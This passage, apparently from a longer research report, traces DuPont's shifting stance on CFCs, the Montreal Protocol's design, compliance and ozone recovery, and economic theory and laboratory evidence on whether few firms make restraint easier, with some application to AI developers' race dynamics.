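DuPont began looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts its spending in the second half of the decade at about $70 million, while Linden gives $15 million for the late 1970s. They may be counting different things. By 1980 the company had published a list of compounds that met its environmental criteria and suited some uses of CFCs, but it then stopped nearly all work on substitutes.

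Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Linden links the decision to Ronald Reagan's election in November 1980, after which no further regulation was expected. The two explanations are compatible, since nobody would pay more for a substitute unless regulation took CFCs off the market. The science had also become less alarming. National Academy reports in 1982 and 1983 put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4 percent, down from earlier estimates of 10 to 15 percent.

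DuPont also worked to prevent regulation. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending limits on CFCs beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together producers and users. The users included small refrigeration businesses in every congressional district, which were more effective lobbyists than a few large chemical companies.

DuPont's spokesmen also told one scientific meeting after another that the CFC market was "mature". This mattered because ozone loss looked tolerable in the newer forecasts if production stayed flat. In 1984 the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a talk that the market was growing, and a DuPont manager called the figures scandalously wrong. Cicerone was right; Linden reports that output grew by about 7 percent a year in this period.

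DuPont officials said they didn't know about the growth until 1986, and one pointed out that the data from 1980 to 1983 had looked flat once smoothed. Robert Watson, an influential atmospheric scientist who had believed the company, later said "we now know that they were stating lies". A recession depressed sales in 1982, so the company's error could have been an honest mistake for a year or two, but that is harder to believe by 1985 because DuPont was the largest seller.

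### The reversal of September 1986

In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica had been disappearing every spring. Researchers had expected a slow decline over decades, and no model had predicted a hole. They disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it, but the news revived the political debate over CFCs. In March 1986 EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent studies showing that CFC production would grow unless governments limited it.

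That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began reviewing the evidence using the higher production figures. They used models similar to those in a World Meteorological Organization report from the previous year and found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its current level, and senior managers agreed.

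DuPont announced its new position in September, in a statement signed by Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division. The company said that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but that it supported an international agreement to limit them because scientists could not yet specify a safe rate of growth. It added that substitutes could be on sale in volume within roughly five years if companies had enough incentive.

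DuPont was now asking only for limits on growth, and only if its rivals were bound too. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough with substitutes and wanted to use the rules against its European competitors. In the United States, the EPA and environmental groups wanted CFCs gone within ten years, while DuPont preferred twenty to thirty. In September 1987 it supported the Montreal Protocol, which initially required production to fall by half.

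### Three weeks in March 1988

Stronger evidence against chlorine came in the same month as the treaty, when a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and measured chlorine monoxide, the compound produced in the first step of the ozone-destroying reaction. Its concentration rose to about 500 times the normal level as ozone fell sharply, according to C&EN (1988), the American chemists' magazine.

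In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused in a letter on 4 March. He repeated the promise of 1975, but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists brought together by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. After the report came out, he and Steed told the head of the Freon division that production would have to end almost completely for the ozone layer to recover. Senior managers accepted this in less than a week, and DuPont announced the phase-out on 24 March.

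How fast that was depends on the starting point:

| Starting point | Time until the announcement of 24 March 1988 |
|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | 13 years 9 months |
| DuPont's newspaper pledge, 30 June 1975 | 12 years 9 months |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | 2 years 10 months |
| DuPont's support for limits, September 1986 | 18 months |
| Heckert's refusal, 4 March 1988 | 20 days |
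| Ozone Trends Panel report, 15 March 1988 | 9 days |

INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business school teaching case, describes "nearly two decades of tergiversation", or evasion. The delay was several years shorter than that if it is counted from the public warning. Counting only the week in which managers made the decision leaves out the almost two years they had already spent preparing to leave the business.

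The announcement was also only a commitment, and the Los Angeles Times noted in *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* that DuPont had given no timetable, whereas makers of foam food containers promised to stop using CFCs by the end of the year. Glas (1988) then gave the turn of the century as the target date in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*. DuPont later planned to finish the phase-out in 1994, but car makers needed coolant for older vehicles, and the American government asked it to continue for another year. DuPont therefore gave up CFCs about two decades after the warning. Producers worldwide made nearly 19 billion pounds of CFCs between 1978 and 1988 alone, by Linden's count.

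### How DuPont resisted a faster end

After promising to stop producing CFCs, DuPont disputed how soon it should do so. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. Falkner writes that when governments met that year to tighten the treaty, DuPont still doubted that a complete phase-out by 1997 was possible.

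In October 1991 DuPont brought forward its own deadline for phasing out CFCs to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It was responding to new findings that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, and it also urged the EPA to speed up the official timetable. Within the previous two years, DuPont had called a 1996 deadline severely disruptive. Progress with substitutes may explain the reversal, but the episode is a reason to discount what companies say about how fast they can change.

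DuPont defended hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) for longer. HCFCs are close relatives of CFCs that still contain chlorine, but most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. One of them, HCFC-123, has less than 2 percent of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-12, a common refrigerant. Environmental groups wanted to ban many HCFCs. DuPont replied that refrigerator makers had no other replacement in sufficient volume, and that even the threat of a ban would deter investment and keep customers using CFCs longer.

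DuPont's argument for HCFCs was reasonable, because a chemical that does a fiftieth of the damage is a large improvement if the alternative is several more years of CFCs. It was also self-interested, because DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. Congress limited HCFCs anyway in 1990 and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used. By 1991 DuPont accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs but still defended the rest as necessary for the transition.

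### What DuPont stood to lose and gain

DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe count fewer than half a dozen major producers, but the 1972 panel included nineteen companies, so there were smaller ones too. High transport costs kept production close to the main markets.

CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. Falkner, citing a Harvard case study, puts them at 2 percent of its revenue in 1987, with profit margins below the company's average. They were steady earners but had become a bulk commodity, and large customers demanded discounts.

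The substitutes looked like a better business than CFCs. DuPont expected to sell them at 5 to 10 times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common CFCs. The substitutes were also hard to make, which would keep small competitors out. Customers could afford the higher price because the coolant is a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would pay it only if they could no longer buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs before it could sell the substitutes.

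A ban could raise a CFC producer's revenue even if it cut demand. Suppose a company sells 100 units of CFCs at $1 each, for revenue of $100. A ban then eliminates 60 percent of demand because customers recycle, use less or switch to something else entirely. If the company sells substitutes to the other 40 percent at $5 each, the bottom of DuPont's expected range, its revenue doubles to $200.

Profit depends on what the substitutes cost to make. In 1987 a group of experts convened by the EPA estimated that cost at 3 to 5 times the cost of CFCs. Taking $1 as the base for that range, and assuming that each unit of CFCs had cost $0.90 to make, gives these results:

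| Product | Units | Price | Cost per unit | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 100 | $1 | $0.90 | $100 | $10 |
| Substitute at the low cost estimate | 40 | $5 | $3 | $200 | $80 |
| Substitute at the high cost estimate | 40 | $5 | $5 | $200 | $0 |

The profit could be eight times as large or disappear. The calculation also excludes the cost of research and new factories, which was hundreds of millions of dollars for each substitute. If customers found other solutions and bought only 20 units, even revenue would be no higher than before.

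DuPont had expected to sell electronics companies a replacement for CFC-113, the solvent they used to clean circuit boards and the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Many of those companies instead switched to water-based cleaning or changed their process so that the boards needed no cleaning. Congress also taxed the windfall that producers would otherwise have made as CFCs became scarce. Falkner concludes that the chemical industry lost a profitable niche market and that no solution benefited everyone.

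### Which explanation fits the dates?

People have offered four main explanations for DuPont's conduct. Each fits some of the dates better than others:

| Explanation | Drops substitute research, early 1980s | Backs limits, September 1986 | Announces phase-out, March 1988 | Resists a 1996 deadline, January 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New science | Fits: forecasts had improved | Partly: growth was the main news | Fits closely | Poor fit |
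| Profit from substitutes | Fits: no market without rules | Fits | Explains the decision but not its date | Fits: plants were not ready |
| Fear of stricter US rules | Fits: the threat had receded | Fits | Partly: DuPont went beyond the EPA | Fits |
| Reputation | Poor fit | Little evidence | Fits | Poor fit |

DuPont says it gave up CFCs because of the science. McFarland (2007) told Congress in *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D* that the company had acted voluntarily and alone in response to the panel's report, more than two years before governments agreed to a phase-out. Another DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

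The sequence of events in March 1988 supports them. Heckert refused the senators on 4 March, and the economics of CFCs can't have changed much in the next twenty days. But the silence about money proves little, because DuPont had already worked out the commercial case in 1986. Falkner also points out that the panel's report did not settle the science or dictate a policy. DuPont could have kept defending the treaty as a fair compromise, as most CFC users did.

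The scientific explanation is weaker for 1986. DuPont said then that there was no immediate danger and that an adequate understanding was many years away. The main new fact was growth in production, which DuPont's market share had put it in a good position to notice earlier.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont pursued profit, helped by the political shock of the ozone hole and the threat of American rules. Their argument fits DuPont's 1986 reversal well. Glas said openly that with $3 billion of CFCs sold worldwide and regulation about to eliminate 70 percent of that, there was "a tremendous market potential".

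The strength of this explanation depends partly on how ready the substitutes were, and experts disagree about that. *lost in ozone again* (2011) sets out an exchange between Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, and the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. Parson holds that all the advances that proved the substitutes viable came after governments decided on the 50 percent cut, and because of that decision. Pielke replies that DuPont identified the leading candidate, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980.

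Both can be right, because a company can patent a process long before it has a working factory and a chemical that has passed its safety tests. Days after the 1988 announcement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that DuPont's replacements for key uses were at least five years away. One promising solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, also finds that the Montreal Protocol increased research and innovation on alternatives. DuPont knew roughly which chemicals it would sell, but it was taking a real risk that they would fail or that a rival would reach the market first.

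Fear of American rules is closely tied to the profit motive, since the rules would create the market for substitutes. But fear also explains why DuPont looked for substitutes when regulation threatened in the 1970s, stopped when the threat receded and resumed when it returned. In 1986 Steed and the head of the Alliance believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and EPA officials were talking about an immediate cut of 85 percent. A gentler international limit was a better option for DuPont than that.

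That explanation works less well for 1988. The rules the EPA proposed in December 1987 only matched the treaty's 50 percent cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. In September 1988, six months after DuPont's announcement, the agency's head said for the first time that countries must go further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). DuPont was ahead of its regulator, though perhaps not ahead of the rules it expected. Maxwell and Briscoe say its officials knew the panel's findings would soon bring the deadlines forward.

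Reputation helps explain the hurry. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that other producers would publicly leave the business if DuPont didn't, and wanted the company to go first and get most of the credit. Heckert had also repeated the 1975 promise in writing eleven days before the panel reported. Breaking it would have embarrassed the whole company to protect 2 percent of its revenue. But DuPont had put up with bad publicity for a decade before that, so concern for its reputation was not enough while CFCs had no replacement that customers would buy.

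A fifth explanation, expiring patents, is popular but weak. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the industry had backed the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and the replacements would be more profitable. Some sceptics even claimed that the manufacturers had invented the ozone problem to sell new chemicals. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the dates support them. American patents then lasted 17 years, so those on the original compounds of the 1930s must have run out decades before 1986. The lack of patents may help explain why CFCs had become a poor business, but it doesn't explain why DuPont changed course when it did.

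DuPont probably changed its position in 1986 because it expected regulation and had substitutes that only regulation could make profitable, and the panel's report and the old promise probably explain why it decided to give up CFCs in 1988. The small number of producers does not explain the change, because DuPont was already the dominant one in 1975, when it was fighting restrictions. DuPont also could not end the industry's CFC production alone. *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, published in The Christian Science Monitor later in 1988, quoted an industry figure who suspected that other companies would keep making CFCs and fill the gap.

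## How did one producer's decision become a worldwide phase-out?

Rivals in Europe, Japan and the developing world knew how to make CFCs and could have supplied DuPont's customers. Even without those customers, the other producers would have replaced DuPont's quarter of the market in a little over four years by growing at the mid-1980s rate of 7 percent a year. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so the effect on the ozone layer is the same whoever releases them.

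Governments made the phase-out worldwide through the Montreal Protocol. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed it in September 1987, six months before DuPont's announcement. At first it required only a 50 percent cut in CFCs, and some large countries stayed out, but its rules penalised staying out and made its limits easy to tighten.

### What the treaty required

The treaty's original text (FCDO, 1990) defined a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. A country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 consumed 80. Governments could calculate this from factory and customs records without tracking who bought each refrigerator. The treaty also weighted each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so a country could choose which CFCs to cut first.

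Industrial countries had to hold both production and consumption at their 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them to 80 percent of those levels from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could wait ten years longer. According to the text on LawReader, a producing country could exceed the final production limit by up to 15 percent of its 1986 output, either to supply those developing countries or to take over production from another member. A country that made 100 tonnes in 1986 could therefore still make 65. The 50 percent cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the voting members, representing two-thirds of members' consumption, decided otherwise.

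No country had to act alone, because the treaty would take effect only after at least eleven ratifications from members representing two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption. Qanoon, an Omani legal database, lists ratifications by Canada in June 1988, Denmark on 16 December and Finland on 23 December. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

Article 4 restricted trade with countries that did not join. Within a year, members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members. They then had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those too. They also had to consider banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when they calculated their consumption. If the country in the example sold its 30 tonnes of exports to non-members, its consumption would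 be counted as 110 tonnes instead of 80, so those exports would use up part of its own allowance.

Article 6 required a review of the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, based on current science, technology and economics. According to Andersen and colleagues, the UN Environment Programme's head, Mostafa Tolba, set up expert panels that published without political censorship. For the technology panel, he favoured industry and military experts whose organisations had already pledged to give up the chemicals. So the panel had members who knew the factories and whose employers no longer had a reason to say that giving up the chemicals was impossible.

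### Why join instead of free-riding?

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that trade restrictions changed countries' incentives. In an invented example with ten identical countries, giving up CFCs costs a country 3 but protects the ozone layer, which benefits each of the ten by 1. If all ten give them up, each gains 10 and pays 3, leaving it 7 better off. But if only nine do, the tenth gains 9 and pays nothing, so each country is tempted to free-ride, just as companies A and B were.

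Now suppose that members refuse to trade with non-members, and that each broken trading link leaves both countries worse off by 1. The table shows what a country gets from joining or staying out.

| Other countries that have joined | Join, free trade | Stay out, free trade | Join, trade restricted | Stay out, trade restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
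| 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

With trade restricted, a country that joins when six others have already done so gets 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 from the treaty, minus 3 for lost trade with the three outsiders, for a total of 1. If it stays out, it gains 6 from the others' restraint but loses 6 in trade, for a total of 0. The remaining countries therefore want to join once six have, but not before. A country that joins alone still loses 11, even with the restrictions. A threshold for entry into force helps because it lets countries promise to join without taking any loss until enough others have promised too.

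The threat of trade restrictions also has to be believable, since they hurt members too. Barrett argues that members would want to impose them, because factories could otherwise move to non-member countries and undo the cuts.

The threat of trade restrictions mattered more for some countries than for others. Barrett cites an American government estimate that put the treaty's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits at more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States therefore didn't need a threat to act, much like company A when slowing cost it only 2. Andersen and colleagues credit the treaty's early momentum partly to the trade barriers, but also to the signatures of nearly all the main producing and consuming countries. China and India, which had large home markets to supply, had not signed, and the prospect of trade restrictions alone did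 not bring them in.

### Why European producers came round

France's Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended, and Britain's ICI was slow to accept the science even after that. Yet the big producers soon cooperated. In late 1987 and early 1988, Falkner reports, thirteen CFC producers from around the world set up joint programmes to test whether possible substitutes were toxic or harmed the environment. They still competed to make and sell the substitutes. DuPont spent over $30 million searching for them in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

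Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, moved furthest. In December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut, it backed an eventual phase-out. In April 1989 it brought its deadline forward to 1995, as did Solvay, the only other German producer, and Hoechst stopped in 1994. Greenpeace activists climbed cranes at its Frankfurt plant in the summer of 1989, but the company had already decided by then. CFCs had become a small and troublesome business for Hoechst, as they had for DuPont. They brought in only about 0.5 percent of Hoechst's revenue, and the company was already shifting from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialities.

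Both German companies asked their government to press for the same cuts across Europe so that their competitors would face them too. Germany proposed a 1995 deadline to the European Community, while Britain, France and Spain insisted on 2000. The Community settled on 2000, with an earlier end if possible. The next day President Bush committed the United States to the same deadline, provided safe substitutes were available.

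Corporate leadership probably sped up a process that governments had made hard to stop. DuPont's announcement split the industry at a useful moment, but Hoechst's first pledge followed pressure from parliament, and both companies acted after the treaty had already limited the CFC market. Falkner, however, takes these events as evidence that corporate decisions, more than science or diplomacy, made a full phase-out possible.

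Even then, the companies' policy positions tended to follow their products. DuPont and Atochem invested in HCFCs, transitional chemicals that still damage ozone a little, and the US-based industry alliance opposed hasty limits on them. ICI invested more heavily in chlorine-free HFCs and urged the British government to support an early switch. By the early 1990s, most European governments wanted tighter HCFC limits than the United States did.

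### London, Copenhagen and the fund

Members met in London in June 1990 and Copenhagen in November 1992 to tighten the treaty. For industrial countries, the rules changed as follows:

| Agreement | CFC limits, relative to 1986 | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20% cut by mid-1993, 50% by mid-1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, none from 2000 | End dates for halons and two chlorinated solvents |
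| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, none from 1996 | Halons end in 1994; first limits on HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide |

Members could speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covered without ratifying the change. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that Copenhagen's adjustments bound every member from 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. Adding a new chemical required a formal amendment, which applied only to countries that ratified it. London's amendment came into force on 10 August 1992, more than two years after members agreed on it. Members could also go further than the treaty required, according to the amended text in the University of Oslo's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

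The London meeting also created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrial countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of avoiding the banned chemicals. If a refrigerator maker would have spent $1 million on a new production line using CFCs and needs $1.4 million for one without them, the fund can pay the $400,000 difference. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money persuaded them to join after trade restrictions had failed to, though the restrictions still gave both countries a reason not to hold out for too much.

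In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the fund's work from 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

### The customers who moved first

Manufacturers that used CFCs mostly waited at first for chemical companies to offer a replacement, but some soon found their own. European aerosol makers had resisted controls throughout the 1970s. They initially hoped for a substitute that worked in their existing equipment, and chemical companies suggested HCFC-22. Then firms such as Johnson Wax began advertising "ozone friendly" sprays with other propellants, and the rest followed. Most of the industry chose hydrocarbons, which needed some new equipment but cost less than HCFCs. By the end of the 1980s, most European countries were on course to cut aerosol CFCs 90 percent by the end of 1990, and chemical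 companies had lost that market.

Electronics was the bigger surprise, because manufacturers had insisted that they needed CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Chemical companies agreed that it would be harder to replace than the common refrigerants, and the American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to use CFC solvents. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small firm called Petroferm announced that a cleaner derived from natural products could clean the boards instead. Nearly all major electronics companies then promised to stop using CFCs by 1995, and many stopped much earlier. World consumption of CFC-113 fell 54 percent, from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

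Falkner's explanation is that the solvent made up a tiny part of a finished product's cost and did not remain in the product, and that electronics firms had no close ties to chemical suppliers and were used to changing their methods quickly. Refrigerator makers had closer ties to their suppliers and less experience with radical redesign. Their industry's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990.

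Even there, the delay was only partly technical. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. The main German manufacturers campaigned against the design and then adopted it. By 1996 the design had 90 percent of the German household market, although safety rules and industry resistance kept it out of the United States.

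Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 percent of the uses that once needed ozone-depleting chemicals switched to HFCs. For the rest, users chose unrelated technologies, prevented leaks or did without. So although the few producers knew more about CFCs than anyone else, they had been a poor guide to how fast their customers could change.

### The CFC-11 cheats

The treaty relies on governments to report their own production, but scientists can check the total by measuring concentrations in the air. This worked well with CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Natural processes destroy roughly 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, while old foam still leaks some into the air. With no new production, the amount in the air should fall steadily.

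In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, although countries were reporting almost no production. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a northern source. In Hawaii, CFC-11 arrived together with other pollutants from eastern Asia.

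That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that Chinese foam makers had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a rise in emissions of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has firmly located the rest, partly because large areas of the world have no monitoring station close enough to detect it.

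Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase.

The cheating lasted about five years before scientists publicly exposed it, and largely ended within about two years of that. This is a good result for a treaty with no inspectors of its own, but it depended on a gas that anyone can measure far from the factory and on a government willing to act once its own companies were exposed.

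The same method has since revealed a gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. But in November 2026 members could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, and settled for voluntary data sharing and more analysis of HFC-23. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

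### When did countries comply, and has the ozone layer recovered?

Industrial countries had to end CFC production and consumption by 1 January 1996, except for exempt uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 1 January 2010. Most met their deadlines, but Russia kept producing CFCs until the end of 2000, when foreign donors paid to close its plants. The deadlines came 21 and a half years after Molina and Rowland's warning of June 1974 for industrial countries, and 35 and a half years after it for developing countries. Even counting from DuPont's announcement, the gaps were nearly eight and nearly 22 years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

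The ozone layer is healing much more slowly, because the old gases take decades to disappear. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment, due at the end of the year according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), may revise these dates.

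The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributed to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. The agency still expects recovery later this century, and its scientists estimated that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had remained at their 2000 peak.

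One remaining problem is that the London amendment exempted chemicals that manufacturers use up as raw material for other products, on the assumption that little would escape. A 2026 study described by Refindustry found that leaks typically amount to 3.6 percent of production, and that use of these chemicals as raw material rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Cutting the leaks to 0.5 percent would bring recovery at middle latitudes forward from 2073 to 2066. (These dates are later than WMO's 2040, probably because the study tracks ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine rather than ozone itself.) The United Nations' *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) had estimated that eliminating such leaks would bring recovery forward by almost four years.

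## Does a small number of actors make restraint easier in theory and in experiments?

There were few CFC producers both when they fought restrictions and when they accepted them, so their history is not evidence of how much small numbers helped. Economists have tried to isolate the effect with theory and with laboratory markets of different sizes.

The best-known argument comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A shared good, such as clean air, benefits everyone in a group whether or not they help provide it. Olson expected small groups to provide such goods more readily because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice if a member does nothing. Bargaining is also easier, since two companies have one relationship to manage while six have fifteen.

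Suppose a safety measure costs 4 and is worth 10 to an industry, divided equally among its companies. With two companies, each gains 5, so either would pay for the measure alone. With five, each gains only 2, which is less than the cost, so each would wait for another to pay. If the benefit is instead divided by company size, a company that makes up half of the larger group still gains 5 and would pay for the measure alone.

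This argument covers only benefits the group itself enjoys. DuPont was the largest CFC producer, but nearly everyone the ozone layer protects had no stake in making CFCs. DuPont's large share of the industry therefore gave it little reason to act. AI developers would have a stronger reason if they believed a disaster would ruin them too.

Group size may also matter less than Olson thought. In a standard test, people decide how much money to keep and how much to put into a pot that pays out to the whole group. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with groups of up to 100, in which Olson's logic did not generally account for what people did. In an earlier series with 5,220 participants, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and Heinrich found that small groups behaved much like large ones. But a company that holds back may lose its market,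 which is a far greater loss than the small sum a participant risks by giving too much in these games.

### How the threat of retaliation works

Companies that compete year after year can punish one another for cheating. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) gives the standard result for *n* equal companies that sell the same product to buyers who always choose the cheapest. Let the industry's profit be 1 per period when all the companies keep the price high.

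1. If everyone cooperates, each company earns 1/*n* in every period.
2. A company that slightly undercuts the others takes every customer and earns 1, but only once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything again.
3. Let δ be the weight a company puts on the next period, so that δ = 0.9 makes a dollar next period worth 90 cents now. Cooperating forever is then worth (1/*n*) × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 1/[*n*(1 − δ)].
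4. Cooperation pays if this is at least 1, which means that δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two companies, 0.8 for five and 0.83 for six. Larger groups need more patience because each member can gain more from cheating, relative to its own share. Most of the increase comes from the first few companies added, and a sixth makes little difference.

A "period" here is the time a company can cheat before the others respond, and its length can matter far more than the number of companies. If each company values $1.10 next year the same as $1 today, and rivals respond within a month, δ is about 0.992, and even 100 companies could cooperate. If rivals take five years, δ is about 0.62, which is enough for two companies but not for three.

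The result also assumes that punishment eliminates all of a cheating company's later profit. In a technology race, a company that secretly pushes ahead may keep its lead after the others find out. If it keeps a share *w* of the industry's profit in every later period, the threshold rises to (1 − 1/*n*)/(1 − *w*).

| Companies | Cheat keeps nothing | Cheat keeps 10% | Cheat keeps 20% | Cheat keeps 50% |
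|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | Cooperation fails |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.93 | Cooperation fails | Cooperation fails |

The threat of retaliation cannot sustain cooperation, however patient the companies are, if a company that cheats can keep at least an equal share of the market permanently. An equal share is half the market for two companies and a sixth for six, so two companies can tolerate a larger lasting lead. But if the winner of an AI race would hold half the market for good, even two companies could not rely on this threat.

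### When racing endangers everyone

Retaliation is a stronger threat among AI developers than among price-cutting rivals, who lose only money, because developers that retaliate by racing may also raise the risk of a disaster that ruins them all. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, the safe level of capability rises steadily, and going beyond it exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can't both keep racing, because either would gain by slowing down for a while even if the other didn't. At intermediate levels of risk, they may settle into either pattern, depending on what each expects of the other.

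In that middle range, whether a firm gains by cheating can depend on how long the cheating stays hidden. If the risk is constant beyond the safe level, their formula with one set of sample values makes mutual pacing worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival sees it at once, but 0.41 if it stays hidden for one unit of the model's time, so the delay alone is enough to make cheating the better choice.

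A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that cannot restart once they stop. In the model, if everyone sees a stop immediately and all know that the others are rational, the race ends by a definite point. Once the danger is high enough, the last firm still racing would rather stop than continue alone. The firm before it can foresee this and stops too, and so on. This argument works for any number of firms. But if news of a stop travels slowly, two firms may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop.

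*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about races in which the winner gains a large advantage. In its model, fear of coming second erodes the value of waiting, so competitors race however large the shared catastrophe would be. Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether a company that waits can still catch up after a rival pulls ahead.

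### What people do in laboratory markets

In many experiments, students play companies that each choose how much to produce. Higher total output lowers the price, so the group earns most if each company produces less than it would choose on its own. Collusion here is therefore a form of restraint, though it harms customers.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, compared markets of two, three, four and five companies in which participants could not talk to each other. Pairs sometimes limited production. Groups of four or more produced at least about as much as theory predicts for companies that each maximize their own immediate profit. Other studies have since found similar patterns, but *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* notes one in which pairs colluded more often than groups of three, though the difference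 was not statistically significant among managers.

Results change when participants can talk to each other. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, put 180 participants into markets of two, four or six companies for 24 rounds. Half of the markets had a chat window. In a two-company market, each company earned 1,089 a round if both produced the selfish amount of 33 units, and about 1,225 if both limited output to 24.75. With six companies, limiting output roughly doubled each one's profit, from 200 to 408.

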